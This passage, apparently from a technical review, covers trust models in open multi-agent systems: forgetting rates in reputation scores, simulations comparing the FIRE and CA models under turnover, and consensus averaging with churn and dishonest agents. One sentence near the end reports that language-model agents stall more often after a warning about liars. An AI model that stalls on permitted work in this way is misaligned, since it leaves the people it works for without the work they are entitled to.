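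With the lower weight, a buyer that stops dealing with anyone below 0.7 would catch a complete betrayal after four bad dealings, but it would also reject the honest seller about a seventh of the time. With the higher weight, it would almost never reject the honest seller but might accept 36 bad dealings in a row from the dishonest one. Halving the standard deviation makes the buyer roughly four times slower to notice a betrayal.

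The loss here is in individual predictability. If a score discounts past behavior quickly, it is a noisy guide to a stable seller's future behavior, but discounting slowly makes the score misleading when a seller has changed. Honest sellers also find it harder to predict whether buyers will accept them.

Forgetting also makes it easier to recover from a bad record. With w = 0.9, a seller whose score has fallen to 0 needs only seven good dealings to climb back above 0.5, so a cheat could alternate between cheating and recovering indefinitely under the same name. With w = 0.99, the cheat would need 69 good dealings, but so would an honest seller that had just fixed a fault.

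The conflict is less severe for sudden changes than the table suggests, because a buyer can use more than one rule. A seller that succeeds 80% of the time has only about a one in 3,000 chance of failing any given five dealings in a row. The buyer could keep a score that changes slowly and also suspend any seller that fails five times in a row. The suspension rule wouldn't help with small changes. The buyer needs about 200 dealings to tell a success rate of 80% from one of 70%, with a 5% chance of error either way.

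Lygizou and Kalles point out that forgetting at a fixed rate is ineffective because sellers' behaviour changes at different speeds and times.

### Trust models in changing populations

Lygizou and Kalles compared two trust models in simulations under several kinds of change. In FIRE, a customer judges providers by its own experience and by what others report. In their own model, CA ("Create Assemblies"), customers announce a task and providers decide whether they are good enough to accept it.

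In their 2024 simulations, 500 customers used the services of 100 providers scattered over a sphere, and each customer could reach only nearby providers. A service was worth between −10 and 10 points to the customer. Ten providers were good, 40 ordinary, 45 bad and five erratic. Most tests lasted 500 rounds, and the researchers ran each test 10 to 30 times. To imitate an open system, they replaced up to a fixed share of the customers or providers after every round.

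Both models give past results less weight over time. FIRE's settings halve the weight of a customer's own ratings every five rounds, which means multiplying it by about 0.87 each round. A CA provider keeps a score for each customer and type of task, and accepts a task only if the score is at least 0.5. After a success, the score s rises by 0.1 × (1 − s), and after a failure it falls by the same amount. The higher the score, the less a failure lowers it. A new provider with a score of 0.5 therefore drops below the limit after one failure, while one with a score of 0.9 does so only after 17 failures in a row.

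The 2025 simulations used a revised version of CA in which a provider checks after every job whether the result was worth more than zero to the customer. If it wasn't, the provider classifies itself as bad and refuses any request for acceptable or better service until a later job goes well. The table shows which model gave customers more points in each study.

| What changed in each round | Original CA against FIRE (2024) | Revised CA against FIRE (2025) |
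|---|---|---|
| Nothing | FIRE for the first 38 dealings, then CA | CA, except in the first dealing |
| Up to 2% of providers left and others replaced them | FIRE for the first 41 dealings, then CA | CA |
| Up to 10% of providers left and others replaced them | FIRE | CA |
| Up to 30% of providers left and others replaced them | No test | FIRE |
| Up to 10% of customers left and others replaced them | CA | CA |
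| Each provider had a 10% chance of becoming up to 1 point better or worse | FIRE at first, then CA, then FIRE again after about 285 dealings | CA in most early dealings, then FIRE by a little |
| Each provider had a 2% chance of changing type, for example from good to bad | FIRE, by 3.15 points to 2.64 | CA, except in the first dealing |

The results depend largely on where each model stores its experience. When customers leave a system that uses FIRE, they take their opinions of providers with them, so the remaining customers have fewer witnesses to ask. In CA, the providers hold the experience, so CA performs worse when they leave. As the replacement limit for providers rose from 2% to 10% per round, customers lost about one point with FIRE, four with the original CA and two with the revised one.

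In 2024, both models' performance fell most when providers changed type. This is probably partly because high CA scores fall slowly, so a provider that has just turned bad keeps accepting work because of its past successes. The revision raised CA's result in this test by about two points.

The revised model judges a provider by its latest job alone. This discards old results as quickly as possible, but it also leads to misjudgements. For example, an ordinary provider whose results average 2 points with a standard deviation of 2 would score zero or less about 16% of the time. Each time, it would classify itself as bad and turn down work that it could usually do well. Lygizou and Kalles suspect that the original version suits long-established providers whose abilities don't change. In the simulations, the benefit of stopping bad providers early usually outweighed the harm from these misjudgements,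 perhaps because almost half the providers were bad.

There are two reasons not to apply these results directly to open systems. The researchers kept the proportions of good and bad providers constant, so newcomers never changed the overall quality of the market. The agents were also all honest, so the simulations tested the models against turnover and faults, but not against malice. Lygizou and Kalles suggest that CA would need financial penalties to deter dishonest providers, and they note that a dishonest customer with several identities could use false ratings to distort a provider's view of its own ability.

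### Averaging while members come and go

Turnover also affects groups that try to agree on a number by averaging. In the model by Hendrickx and Martin, replacing an agent with probability p at each step leaves a large group with a lasting disagreement of about pσ², where σ² is the variance of newcomers' numbers.

A simplified version of the argument shows where this value comes from. Let V be the variance in a group of n agents. An averaging step removes V/n on average. A replacement removes one agent's share of the old variance and adds a newcomer's, which changes the variance by about (σ² − V)/n. The variance stops changing when the two effects balance:

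(1 − p)V = p(σ² − V), which gives V = pσ².

The exact proof also has to follow the group's average, because newcomers pull it up or down. Hendrickx and Martin tracked the square of the average and the average of the squares, and showed that simple linear equations predict the expected values of both. If newcomers' numbers have a mean of zero, the expected square of the group's average settles at

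σ² × (1 + p) / (2n + p − 1).

In a group of 25 with p = 0.05, this is about 2.1% of σ², so the group's average is typically off by about 15% of σ. With a million agents, the average would be almost exactly right, but a typical agent's number would still differ from it by about 22% of σ, because pσ² doesn't shrink as the group grows. The average therefore stays predictable despite turnover, and becomes more so in larger groups, but the members are no longer guaranteed to ever agree.

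The group's average also still depends on the numbers of agents that have left, which cancel out some of the chance variation. If replacements are very rare, the expected square of the average is σ²/(2n − 1), about half the value for n fresh numbers. The influence of former members is useful for estimating something fixed, such as the temperature of a room, but is a drawback if the goal is the average of the present members, such as the stock that today's warehouses hold.

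Hendrickx and Martin studied one simple rule, so a better rule might make smaller errors. In work leading to his 2022 thesis, Charles Monnoyer de Galland derived lower limits on the error of any method in which agents learn the average of the current members' numbers through random contacts between pairs. These limits exist because information takes time to spread. Suppose an agent belongs to a group of 100 but hasn't yet heard the numbers of 20 newcomers. Even if it knows everything else, its best estimate of the average has an expected squared error of 20σ²/100², so it is typically off by about 4.5% of σ. More frequent contact can reduce this error, but no calculation can remove it.

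The averaging model assumes that every agent follows the rule. A short calculation shows the effect of having one of the 25 agents always report the same false number and never leave. Without replacements, it eventually pulls all the honest agents to that number. If one step in twenty replaces an honest agent with an honest newcomer, the honest agents' average settles about 42% of the way from the true mean to the false number. If one step in five does, the average settles only 13% of the way.

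Turnover therefore weakens this liar's influence, because newcomers keep bringing in honest numbers. But with one replacement in five steps, the lasting disagreement would be about 20% of σ² even without the liar, compared with 5% at the lower rate. The protection also disappears if the newcomers include agents working with the liar.

Researchers who study lying and changing participation together have reached very different limits, depending on their assumptions. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden cite a procedure by Rafael Pass and Elaine Shi in which members of a fixed list may go offline and come back. It works as long as most active members are always honest and messages arrive within a known time. In 2013, John Augustine, Gopal Pandurangan and Peter Robinson studied a harder case, in which members are constantly replaced and each hears from only a few neighbours. Their procedure gets almost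 all honest members to agree, but only if the number of liars stays below roughly the square root of the group's size. In a group of a million, that is at most about 1,000 liars, or 0.1%.

### Theorems, tuning choices and simulation results

Adaptive participation has been proved to conflict with finality, so a better procedure can't remove the conflict. A designer can only change the proof's assumptions, for example by requiring honest members to stay online. Lasting disagreement among agents that average has also been proved, but only for that averaging rule and for groups whose members keep changing.

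The conflict over forgetting depends on a tuning choice. A given forgetting rule mathematically fixes how much delay comes with a steadier score, but the buyer chooses the weight and can set it differently for small and large orders. Someone who buys pencils can forget slowly, since a few bad dealings cost little.

The comparisons between FIRE and CA are the least secure of these findings because they come from simulations. The finding that language-model agents stall more often after a warning about liars is also experimental and comes from small models. In the test where providers changed type, CA lost to FIRE at first but beat it after Lygizou and Kalles revised how providers judge themselves. The ranking could change again if some providers lied.
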